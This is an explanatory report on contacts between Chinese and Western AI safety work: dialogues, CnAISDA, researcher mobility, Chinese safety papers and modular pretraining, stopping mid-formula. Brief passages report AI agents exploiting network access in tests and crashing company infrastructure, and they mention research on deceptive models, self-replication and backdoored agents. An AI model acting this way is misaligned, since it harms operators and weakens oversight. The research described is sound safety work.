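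The original Consensus sorted safety research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown the limits of prevention. It estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. One of its priorities is for testers to deliberately retrain such a model to cause harm before it is released, to find out what someone who downloaded it could do.

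For a companion report on AI agents, leading developers described their own safety practices. The report sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. For each principle, it compares the rules in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. An engineer building an agent at Alibaba would probably find this more useful than a declaration about red lines. But contributors took part as individuals, so an Alibaba employee's name on the report does not commit the company to anything.

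The International AI Safety Report includes fewer people from Chinese industry. According to Singer and colleagues, the 2025 edition had Zeng Yi on its expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin as a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI on its writing team. Ng also helped write the 2026 edition. None of them works for a company that trains frontier models, although Zhang used to run one.

### How many came from the labs

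The table counts people affiliated with mainland Chinese organisations on four published lists. For the dialogues, it counts those who signed the statements. For the Singapore Consensus, it counts those on the steering committee, writing team, secretariat or list of contributors. Two people hold more than one kind of post. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, is counted under Z.ai, and Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor, is counted under BAAI. The last column counts people from Western developers for comparison.

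| List | Chinese companies that train large models | State-backed laboratories | Universities and academies | Other Chinese organisations | Western developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| IDAIS Venice, 2024 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Only 7 of the 51 Chinese entries belong to staff of companies that train large models. Universities and academies account for 22 and state-backed laboratories for 13. The remaining 9 come from Concordia AI, the state think tank CAICT, the security company RealAI and an investor who chairs the software company AsiaInfo.

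The people from companies were fairly senior, at least at the dialogues. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the Beijing statement. Tang Jie signed in Venice as Z.ai's chief scientist and is also listed as an individual signatory of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal. Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei each had one person on the Singapore list.

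Western companies were no better represented at the first three dialogues, where their only signatory was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, in Venice. Chinese companies' low numbers there probably have more to do with the series being built around scientists than with any special reluctance to take part. In Singapore, where the organisers wanted developers' views, four people from Chinese companies contributed alongside six from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This suggests that some Chinese companies will send people when a host sets out to include industry.

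But they are not always the companies that Western safety researchers most want to reach. Of the nine leading companies that SemiAnalysis reviewed, only Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai appear in the table. StepFun took part in the Shanghai dialogue, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo among the signatories. Staff from Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's report, but DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in neither that report nor the table.

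These signatory lists don't capture all the contact between the two sides. More than 20 experts attended the first dialogue, but only some signed, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The executives who heard the scientists' proposals in Beijing and Shanghai may not have signed anything, so a company may know the arguments well without appearing on a list.

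Private talks are even harder to assess. The Financial Times reported that Western developers held talks with Chinese experts in 2023. Through such talks, a Western company could learn what worried Chinese scientists, but it would probably learn less about what Chinese companies were doing.

Attendance figures for larger events don't show whether AI labs took part. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports more than 300 people at a forum in Shanghai, and its *I-AIIG Hosts Closed-Door Roundtable on Frontier AI Governance in Geneva* (2026) reports more than 40 at a meeting ten days earlier. Both mention industry among those present, but "industry" could mean an AI lab such as DeepSeek or a company that has never trained a model.

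### Concordia AI as a go-between

Concordia AI does much of the work of finding speakers, briefing them, and explaining to each side what the other means by *anquan*. At WAIC in 2025 it hosted an AI Safety and Governance Forum, one of 16 forums on those subjects that year by its count, up from 15 in 2024. It also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes. People from industry attended, but the Chatham House rule prohibits revealing who they were.

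Concordia AI's staff also do much of the work on joint documents. For the 2026 Singapore Consensus, chief executive Brian Tse sat on the steering committee, Oskar Galeev was a lead writer, and Kwan Yee Ng helped coordinate the writing and the secretariat. Tse signed the Shanghai statement at the 2025 WAIC, where Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released their risk framework. Because Concordia AI attends the dialogue, helps write the research agenda and works on a laboratory's framework, it can carry an idea from one to the next even if no company has agreed to adopt it.

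English-speaking readers get much of their news of Chinese AI safety from Concordia AI. This heavy reliance on one intermediary is a drawback, because Concordia AI chooses what to translate and has reason to hope that cooperation goes well. Still, its reporting seems fairly sober. When WAIC released a global action plan in 2025 that called for shared safety testing, Concordia AI pointed out that the plan named no government body to carry it out. It also found that companies' disclosures about putting their safety pledge into practice were too generic to give much insight into any single company.

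### CnAISDA, a network without its own staff

When Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, China had no obvious equivalent for foreign governments to contact. The idea of creating one came up publicly at BAAI's conference in June 2024. According to Singer and colleagues, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, raised it. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and some put up websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, alongside the Paris summit.

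DigiChina lists its eight members:

- BAAI
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Peking University
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Tsinghua University

CnAISDA can connect a foreign institute with much of China's state-backed safety research, but none of its members is a company, so it does not represent Alibaba or DeepSeek.

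The network structure solved a political problem by giving China a representative without making the government choose between rival institutions. It also cost very little. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks. The British and American institutes test models themselves, while CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and leaves testing to members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

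"Safety" comes before "development" in its English name. The Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps to reassure foreigners about safety and officials about development.

For some months it was unclear how much the government supported CnAISDA. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, said at the start that it had government backing. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official of the state economic planner, became the first to confirm this publicly, at a session on development and safety that CnAISDA organised at WAIC. It was the conference's first main session to focus on safety. Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

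The new version of the Chinese companies' safety pledge that CnAISDA released there commits signatories to take part actively in global dialogues on AI safety, the kind of participation the table measures. Concordia AI describes five new companies joining the original 17, which would make DeepSeek a signatory, but AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek had not signed the new version. If DeepSeek did sign, it has not yet visibly kept that promise.

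CnAISDA's later events have also been sessions held alongside larger meetings. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes one at WAIC in July 2026 on evaluation, standards and cooperation. The session's subject is close to that of the London declaration, which put protecting critical infrastructure first among its measures against cyberattacks.

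### Outside the institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco in November 2024 without China. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. CnAISDA did not yet exist. DigiChina could not establish whether Chinese bureaucracy had been too slow, the organisers had wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials had feared the embarrassment of setting up an institute and not being invited.

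Individual Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco meetings, but China had no formal place in the network's technical discussions and joint tests. Joint tests matter because AI evaluations are hard to compare. When two institutes run the same test on the same model, they can find out whether their results agree and, if not, why. An expert who attends as a guest may hear the results, but the expert's colleagues at home have not learned to reproduce them.

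CnAISDA's launch gave the network a possible Chinese member but did not remove the political objections to having one. Contact between pairs of institutions has been easier. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. Even full membership would have done little to involve the companies directly, because CnAISDA does not include them.

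### A hub at Tsinghua

The most recent addition is a permanent workspace, the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽). Tsinghua University announced on 21 July 2026 that it had held a launch ceremony for the hub, together with an international academic symposium on AI safety. The hub is reportedly modelled on Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, which are shared offices for independent safety researchers and those from different organisations.

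If Tsinghua follows those models closely, the hub could give researchers months in a shared office, which dialogues can't offer. They could look at each other's code, argue about failed experiments and start unplanned projects. But Constellation and LISA draw on many independent nonprofits and short-term fellows, and China has very few of either. Tsinghua will have to find researchers elsewhere, perhaps among its own students, state-backed laboratories and companies. The hub would create a new kind of contact if it hosted engineers from companies such as Moonshot, rather than only more Tsinghua professors.

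### The same few people

A common objection to these meetings is that the same senior academics attend all of them, and the lists of names support this. Eight people supplied 20 of the 29 Chinese signatures on the first three IDAIS statements. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed all three, while no company executive signed more than one. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are also on the Singapore steering committee, with Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. Outsiders learn little new about Chinese opinion when the same people agree with Bengio and Russell again.

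The Western side is not much more varied. Bengio, Russell, Gillian Hadfield and Dawn Song also signed all three statements, and three of those four are on the Singapore committee. Some repetition is useful because people who have known each other for years can be franker in private, but relying on the same people is a poor way to reach the engineers who decide how a model is trained.

Defenders of the meetings reply that these academics matter because they advise the state and lead laboratories. They are largely right about the state. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter of praise, and Yao's elite undergraduate class at Tsinghua has supplied many of the people at China's leading AI start-ups. But the laboratories that the regular participants lead are mostly state-backed or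 academic. Zhou runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, and none of the regulars runs DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team. Tang Jie of Z.ai comes closest to combining the two roles.

Concern about AI safety seems to have spread beyond the usual circle. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, first spoke publicly about frontier safety at that year's WAIC, where he warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control. Xi opened the 2026 conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* describes Xi's speech there as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but doubts that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the party's main theory journal the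 day before had treated human control more broadly, as a matter of preserving people's judgement and power.

Nobody can trace those words to a particular dialogue, but ideas could plausibly reach Chinese labs through the state. The labs already treat safety as something the government tells them to do, so a professor who convinces a regulator could change what DeepSeek does without meeting anyone who works there. This route is slow and suits rules better than technical detail. If Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in a common safeguard, a Chinese engineer would need to know how to reproduce the failure and would be unlikely to learn that from a consensus statement.

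## How researchers move between China and the West

An engineer who wants to reproduce a result usually does best to ask the person who got it. This is especially true at the leading AI labs, which keep much of what they learn secret. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had just left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, said in *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025) that people doing core research no longer write papers. When researchers like him change jobs, they bring what they have learned and the friendships they made at work.

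### The stages of a career

Tian Yonglong, a computer vision researcher, left China to study and work in the West and later joined a Chinese company. He earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua, a master's at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*. He worked at Google until May 2024 and joined OpenAI that October. Tencent confirmed in July 2026 that it had hired him, Zheng reported in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (2026). By September he was reportedly leading work on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, for Tencent's Hunyuan team, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

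Undergraduates in China meet classmates who are harder to replace than the course material, most of which is in textbooks everywhere. Andrew Yao's elite class at Tsinghua takes only a few dozen students a year, according to VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27*. Tencent's chief AI scientist came through that class. He and Tian went to the same university and worked together at OpenAI, which may have helped when Tencent was hiring.

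A doctorate abroad teaches a student to choose a research problem and write for an international audience. It also gives the student a supervisor and co-authors who may remain contacts for decades. Yang Zhilin went from Tsinghua to Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author on widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. He founded Moonshot in 2023. Sheehan and Zhuang point out in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) that American start-ups now build on Moonshot's models.

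Employees of a Western lab learn things that outsiders can't learn by reading, such as which promising ideas failed, how much computing power a result really took, and who has to agree before a model is released. This is probably the most useful stage for safety, since developers do much of their testing in-house. It is also the stage people can say least about afterwards. Yao, for example, would not give most of his reasons for leaving Anthropic because they involved internal information.

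Researchers who then return to China can use this experience there. According to Zheng, after Tencent's new chief AI scientist arrived from OpenAI, he discarded a lot of training data that did little for the model and had his team design the model together with the company's consumer app. The Hunyuan team, which used to care a great deal about public rankings, now aims to please users. These changes reflect judgements about how to build a good product. A returnee could also bring back judgements about safety testing, but Zheng's article doesn't mention any.

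Researchers who stay in the West remain contacts for their old classmates. An engineer in Beijing may find a friend at Google DeepMind more useful than a colleague who used to work there, because the colleague's knowledge is going out of date.

### Two researchers named Yao Shunyu

Tencent's chief AI scientist is also called Yao Shunyu. He and the physicist are easy to confuse because both entered Tsinghua in 2015, earned doctorates in the United States, joined a leading American lab in the second half of 2024 and left in September 2025. Written in Chinese, their names differ only in the last character.

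The one at Tencent (姚顺雨) is a computer scientist. At Princeton he developed ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, and at OpenAI he worked on the agents Operator and Deep Research. The Standard dates his move to Tencent to September 2025, but Zheng puts his arrival in December, so September is presumably when he left OpenAI. He explained the move at a Tencent event in June 2026, according to the machine-translated transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*. He said that AI methods had matured and that the hard part now was finding good problems, which Tencent's many products supplied. He was unlikely to list any drawbacks, since a senior Tencent executive had asked him on stage why he moved. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* reports that he also said he wanted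 to set up a long-term organisation in China to build artificial general intelligence.

The physicist Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇) took his doctorate at Stanford and spent just under a year at Anthropic, where he worked on its Claude models. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was his strong disagreement with the company's "anti-china statements", especially a recent one that called China an "adversarial nation". He didn't disclose the rest. He believed that most of his colleagues also disagreed with that statement, but he didn't see how he could stay.

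This is only one resignation, and by his own estimate politics accounted for less than half of the decision. He also did not go to China. Tech Buzz China (2026) reported that he was still at Google DeepMind in June 2026. But his account shows that a company's public position on China can help drive away a Chinese researcher, and Anthropic is one of the places where a Chinese researcher could learn the most about safety. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes growing anti-China sentiment in Silicon Valley, so others may have felt the same and said nothing.

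Other researchers have moved to China at a senior level. Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, went to lead research at ByteDance's Seed lab in early 2025, and NDTV reports that Alibaba recruited Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind to work on Qwen. They went to build better models, and neither is known mainly for safety work. Someone with Wu's authority over research at a company could still do a lot for safety if he wanted to.

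### How many stay and how many return

Moves like these make the news partly because they are unusual. To measure how unusual they are, MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, for *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). It explains its sampling in *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment, later followed up on some authors from MacroPolo's earlier study. Zegart and Johnston (2025), of the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of people named on DeepSeek's papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, and Hoover published an update in June 2026.

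| Study | Sample | How it classifies people | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 867 authors of 186 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers, 2022 | By country of first degree | 47% came from China, up from 29% in 2019 |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 NeurIPS 2019 authors with Chinese first degrees who were at US institutions that year | By current institution | In 2025, 87 were at US institutions, 10 at Chinese ones and 3 elsewhere |
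| Zegart and Johnston | 201 contributors to five DeepSeek papers | By every recorded affiliation | 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions; 49 had been at a US one |
| Hoover Institution | 271 contributors to seven DeepSeek papers | By every recorded affiliation | 145 had only ever been at Chinese institutions; 80 had been at a US one |

MacroPolo's figures show how heavily American research depends on people from China. In 2022 graduates of Chinese universities made up 38% of the top researchers at American organisations, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo puts American and Chinese graduates together at 75%, so there were about as many of one as of the other. (With a margin of error of at least 7 points, the difference between 38% and 37% means nothing.)

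But researchers had become less mobile. In MacroPolo's 2022 sample, 42% worked outside their home country, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Over the same three years, Chinese institutions' share of authors rose from 11% to 28%, while American institutions' share fell from 59% to 42%. MacroPolo and Carnegie both link this to more Chinese researchers working in China from the start of their careers. The shift could have happened without many researchers returning from abroad.

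Sheehan and Zhuang's study suggests that few did. Their 87% is close to the historical rate. *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that up to 2018, nine in ten Chinese students who completed American doctorates in AI stayed for at least five years. Sheehan told KrASIA that America's success in keeping these people was "honestly quite surprising", given years of political tension.

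The 87% figure comes from a sample of only a hundred people. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The study also classifies institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as being at an American institution. And everyone in the sample was already studying or working at an American institution in 2019, so the figure is weak evidence of whether someone who arrived later and finished a doctorate in 2025 would choose San Francisco or Hangzhou.

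That younger group may be behaving differently. Matt White of the Linux Foundation, who visited Chinese labs in April 2026, writes in *Eight Days in China* that Chinese graduates of Stanford, Berkeley and similar universities no longer go to American labs by default. He may be right, but the graduates he met in Chinese labs were those who had gone home, not those working at American companies such as Google.

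The number of returnees is also a poor measure of their influence. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot.

### Why the DeepSeek study looks so different

The Hoover Institution's update reports that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors ended up in China, and that most of those who had spent at least five years in the United States went back. This is compatible with Carnegie's finding that 87% stayed, because Carnegie started with researchers already in the United States, while Hoover started with contributors to a Chinese lab.

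DeepSeek's papers can't show how many Chinese researchers stayed in the United States, because anyone who stayed at a company like Google had little chance of appearing on one. If 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 of them go home to join one company, a study that follows all 1,000 will correctly find that 90% stayed, while a study of the company's staff will correctly find that everyone with American experience went back to China. The Hoover Institution takes its figures on DeepSeek as evidence that the United States has a problem with retention. Carnegie's study is much better evidence on that, and its findings mostly suggest the opposite.

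DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, seems not to depend very much on foreign training. In the update to the DeepSeek study, 53.5% of contributors with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, slightly down from 55.2% a year earlier. Of the 49 people in the first study who had been at an American institution, 31 had been there for just one year.

Even these figures probably exaggerate the foreign connections. Zegart and Johnston took their career histories from OpenAlex, a database of research publications. The American institutions where DeepSeek's contributors supposedly worked include Pfizer, a cancer centre and Boston Children's Hospital. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears in the data as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, though he is better known for running a Chinese trading fund. Most likely, the database sometimes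 mixes up people with the same name, and a single misattributed paper would look the same as a one-year stay in America.

Missing affiliations may bias the result in the same direction. The update covers 356 authors but has affiliations for only 271. In the first study, the people without affiliations had published very little, and Zegart and Johnston thought they were probably junior. If the same is true of the 85 in the update, many of them may be young and have never worked abroad. Also, not everyone credited on these papers is a researcher. DeepSeek's V3 paper credits 197 people, of whom 30 worked only on labelling data and 17 only on business and compliance.

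DeepSeek's most regular contributors have more foreign experience than the rest. Of the thirty-one people who appear on all seven papers, only ten, or about a third, have purely Chinese careers on record, compared with over half of the whole group. If a Western researcher has an old colleague at DeepSeek, that person has quite likely been there for years.

### Interns who have never left China

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and asked to meet their core researchers. Many were interns, mostly doctoral students in their mid-twenties on internships of one or two years. The labs gave them the same access to data, computing power and internal systems as full-time staff. Most came from Chinese universities and had not studied abroad.

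The labs said they rely on students because the field is too new for experience to count for much, so they would rather have a clever 25-year-old than a professor. Universities don't have enough computing power for ambitious experiments. A supervisor who sends a student to a lab can expect publishable work in return, and Moonshot and Tsinghua have written a paper together this way. Western labs offer few internships and give interns less real work, according to Xu, so a Chinese student would find it hard to get the same experience abroad.

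These interns are not isolated from Western research. Xu found that they could discuss technical subjects in English without much trouble and were constantly on X, which is blocked in mainland China. White heard the same from everyone he asked, though the two accounts are not fully independent, because he and Xu visited in the same weeks and shared at least one travelling companion.

An intern at Moonshot who reads an Anthropic researcher's posts every day may know exactly what the researcher thinks about a new training method, while the researcher has no idea that the intern exists. This works well enough for anything people are willing to post in public. But people tend to share half-finished results, and warnings they would rather not broadcast, with someone they have worked with, and the intern has no former supervisor in California to ask.

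Colleagues who studied abroad can fill some of the gap. White describes most labs as a mixture of people trained in China and returnees from American or British universities. The returnees attend international conferences and keep up the lab's foreign connections, while those trained at home tend to know more about the systems that models run on. This arrangement is efficient, but a lab could lose many of its personal ties abroad when a few people leave. If fewer Chinese students go abroad, fewer returnees will be available to replace them.

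The internships could also bring safety ideas from universities into companies. Some of the professors who attend international safety meetings may have students who spend two years training models at a company. A professor who came back worried from a dialogue with Yoshua Bengio could pass that worry on to a doctoral student, who would take it to work. It is unclear whether this happens. Xu met few interns who spent much time on the social consequences of what they were building. Several cheerfully defined artificial general intelligence as the point when AI could replace them. They wanted AI to be safe but regarded that as the government's job.

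### Researchers who specialise in safety

None of the four studies records what its subjects work on, so they can't be used to estimate how many safety researchers move between China and the West. There also seems to be no published count of safety specialists who trained in the West and then returned to China, or of Chinese participants in Western safety fellowships, workshops or residencies, such as MATS or the shared offices at Constellation and LISA.

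Several of the best-known Chinese figures in AI safety have worked abroad, but they went home as accomplished computer scientists and became prominent in safety later. Zhou Bowen worked at IBM, and Andrew Yao taught at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Their connections with Western computer science have been useful for arranging dialogues. However, they had not spent months in a team that tests models for deception, for instance, so they could not teach their students how such a team works.

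Someone could make a rough count of Chinese participants without much work by taking the fellowships' lists of past participants and looking up where each person took a first degree and works now, as MacroPolo did for conference authors. Surnames would be an unreliable guide, since many people with Chinese names grew up in places like Vancouver or Singapore, and a count based on first degrees would miss anyone who left China before university. The count would also have to separate people who travelled from China for a fellowship from those who were already studying in the West, because a programme could have many Chinese participants without reaching anyone who lives in China.

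The number of returnees is probably small. If, purely for illustration, 30 people with Chinese first degrees had completed such fellowships and returned at the rate in Carnegie's sample, three would now be in China. Three people could still make a difference in such a small field, but they would need somewhere to work. White found that most major Chinese labs have safety researchers, whose work is genuine but centres on content moderation, compliance and misuse. Someone who had spent a fellowship studying how models deceive their developers might not find a suitable job at a company.

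Z.ai may soon recruit interpretability researchers from the West. If it spends even a modest part of the ten billion that Tang Jie promised for interpretability, it will need more people with experience in the subject, and Western labs and fellowships are an obvious place to find them. So far, the researchers documented as moving from Western labs to Chinese ones were hired to make models more capable, so hiring an interpretability researcher from Anthropic or Google DeepMind would be new.

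Fellowships could also help people who don't intend to move. A few months in Berkeley or London would give a Chinese doctoral student the former colleagues abroad that Xu's interns lack, if the student could get a visa. If safety researchers behave like the authors in Carnegie's sample, most of those who trained in the West will stay there. They will have old classmates in Chinese labs and a good understanding of both places, so they may be more useful as go-betweens than the few who return, at least while their employers make them feel welcome.

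## Papers and open models as channels that need no meeting

A Chinese doctoral student who can't get a visa for a fellowship in Berkeley can still read most of what the fellows publish. AI researchers usually post a paper online as a preprint, before reviewers have checked it, and many also post their code, data and test questions. Some developers post their models' weights. A researcher abroad can then repeat an experiment, change it and publish the result without contacting the people who ran it first.

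In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and nine colleagues, all at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used published research, public data and open models for much of their project on removing dangerous knowledge from language models. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. They took general training text from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages, and compared their method with nine published by other researchers. One of the three models they worked on was Google's Gemma 4.

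Western tests also reach Chinese developers inside larger software packages. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the laboratory's testing platform, OpenCompass, includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether models are truthful, and Adversarial GLUE, which measures how well they withstand attacks. An engineer who runs a model through the platform may use a Western safety test without having read the paper behind it.

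### Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* gives an average of 6 papers a month over seven months of 2023, before the number rose to nearly 15. By mid-2026 it had reached 50 to 60 a month, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who took the figure from the website for Concordia AI's 2026 report.

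He describes the starting point in 2023 as a couple of papers a month, which is lower than Concordia AI's own figure of six from the time. Measured from six, output has grown eight to ten times. That is still a large increase, but a count of safety papers alone can't show whether safety research grew faster than Chinese research on large models in general. For comparison, he asked AI models to estimate the output of the English-speaking countries. Their estimates ranged from 50 to a few hundred papers a month, so China could be level or far behind.

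The count depends on what Concordia AI includes. For the 2024 edition, a paper needed a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and had to concern either large models or AI models for scientific research. This excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, particularly in interpretability, where much of the work uses small models. Concordia AI also left out military AI and most AI security, such as protecting a model's weights or its data, although securing training data is part of AI *anquan*.

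Concordia AI sorted the papers into research directions adapted from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. These directions include alignment, robustness (whether a model withstands interference) and monitoring, which covers evaluations and interpretability. The categories are sensible, but using a Western definition of safety to select Chinese papers favors those that resemble Western work, so some of the convergence in the database results from how the papers were chosen.

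Concordia AI counted a group as leading if one of its researchers was among the last two or three names on at least three papers, since the people listed there usually supervise the research. Eleven groups qualified, mostly at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking University and Fudan. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was also among them, and ChinaTalk attributes roughly one in ten papers in the database to it.

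Two of the eleven groups are hard to call simply Chinese. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and the safety research from ByteDance's Responsible AI team came from staff based in the United States. The Center for AI Safety put one of that team's papers, on making models forget dangerous or private material, on its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023.

The companies' share of the papers depends on how one counts joint work. For example, researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI studied how attackers could plant hidden weaknesses in AI agents, and AI Safety in China reports that Tsinghua and Ant Group developed a security framework for the agent OpenClaw. Counting every paper that names a company would give a higher share than counting only those supervised by a company employee. By the stricter measure, Chinese model developers seem to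 have played a small part, at least in 2024, when ByteDance's American team was the clearest example.

Companies also disclose safety problems in the technical papers that describe their models, where a reader looking for safety research could easily miss them. Colville searched several labs' papers for incidents involving agents and found agents exploiting network access that their test environments already allowed, in some cases crashing the company's own infrastructure. None of the papers disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident in someone else's systems.

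### Papers with Western relatives

The host of The Cognitive Revolution thinks nearly every Chinese safety paper he looked at has a close Western counterpart. Some of his examples support a claim of borrowing much better than others.

*R²AI: Towards Resistant and Resilient AI in an Evolving World*, a September 2025 paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in its opening paragraph. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, was the supervising author. David Dalrymple led the cited paper, which appeared in 2024. He and his co-authors want AI systems to come with strong safety guarantees. Their approach needs a model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks one against the other.

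Zhou and his colleagues used that programme as part of the motivation for their own, but the goal in their title is resilience. A resilient system can recover from the kind of failure that a guarantee is meant to rule out beforehand. *R²AI* is a position paper, so it offers a proposal rather than an experimental finding.

*DeceptionBench*, from October 2025, is a benchmark for deceptive behaviour by AI systems in realistic situations. The host compares it to the work of Apollo Research, which is probably best known for studying deception. Their shared subject is weak evidence of borrowing, because a team could decide to test models for deception after reading Apollo's papers, after reading one of the Chinese policy documents that mention the risk, or after finding deception in its own model.

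*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, from March 2026, bears a more distinctive resemblance to Western safety writing. Its abstract begins by criticising researchers who neglect "the discrepancy between surface compliance and internal unaligned representations". This means a model might behave well in every test while remaining internally indifferent to the values it appears to follow. Western safety researchers have worried about this for years, and the host calls the sentence a "total LessWrong cultural victory", after the online forum where many of them write. The title indicates that the Chinese researchers looked for the cause inside the model. They clearly share the Western concern, though it's unclear from one sentence where they picked it up.

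Dates can also leave it unclear who influenced whom. In December 2024 a Chinese group published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, and the host compares it with experiments by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, at roughly the same time. The phrase "red line" also has more than one possible source. In Beijing that March, the International Dialogues on AI Safety had proposed a red line against AI systems that copy themselves, but China's premier, Li Qiang, had already spoken of red lines for AI at Davos in January.

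When Tsinghua launched its AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers showed slides with the logos of Apollo Research, METR, Palisade, Redwood Research and the British AI Security Institute, whose earlier work they credited as an inspiration.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

A talk at an event around WAIC in July 2026 was titled "Toward Decoupling Capability Growth from Risk Growth: Isolating Hazardous Capabilities in Mixture of Experts". The host of The Cognitive Revolution recognised the idea as GRAM, a method that the company AE Studio developed with researchers at Anthropic, and believed the Chinese team had reached it independently.

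Both methods address the same problem. Knowledge that helps a biologist make a vaccine can help someone else make a weapon, and a neural network stores it in the same parameters as everything else. Safety training leaves that knowledge in place, and people who download the model can undo the training. A better approach would keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the network, which the developer could remove before release.

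*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model from scratch with a small added module for each sensitive subject, using text labelled by subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns only some of the time. When it trains on general text, the rest of the network always learns. The researchers also occasionally switch on a random module so that general performance doesn't come to depend on whether the modules are there. After training, a developer can switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for a trusted laboratory.

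They measure what remains by comparison with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same error ÷ training it needed to reach its own final error

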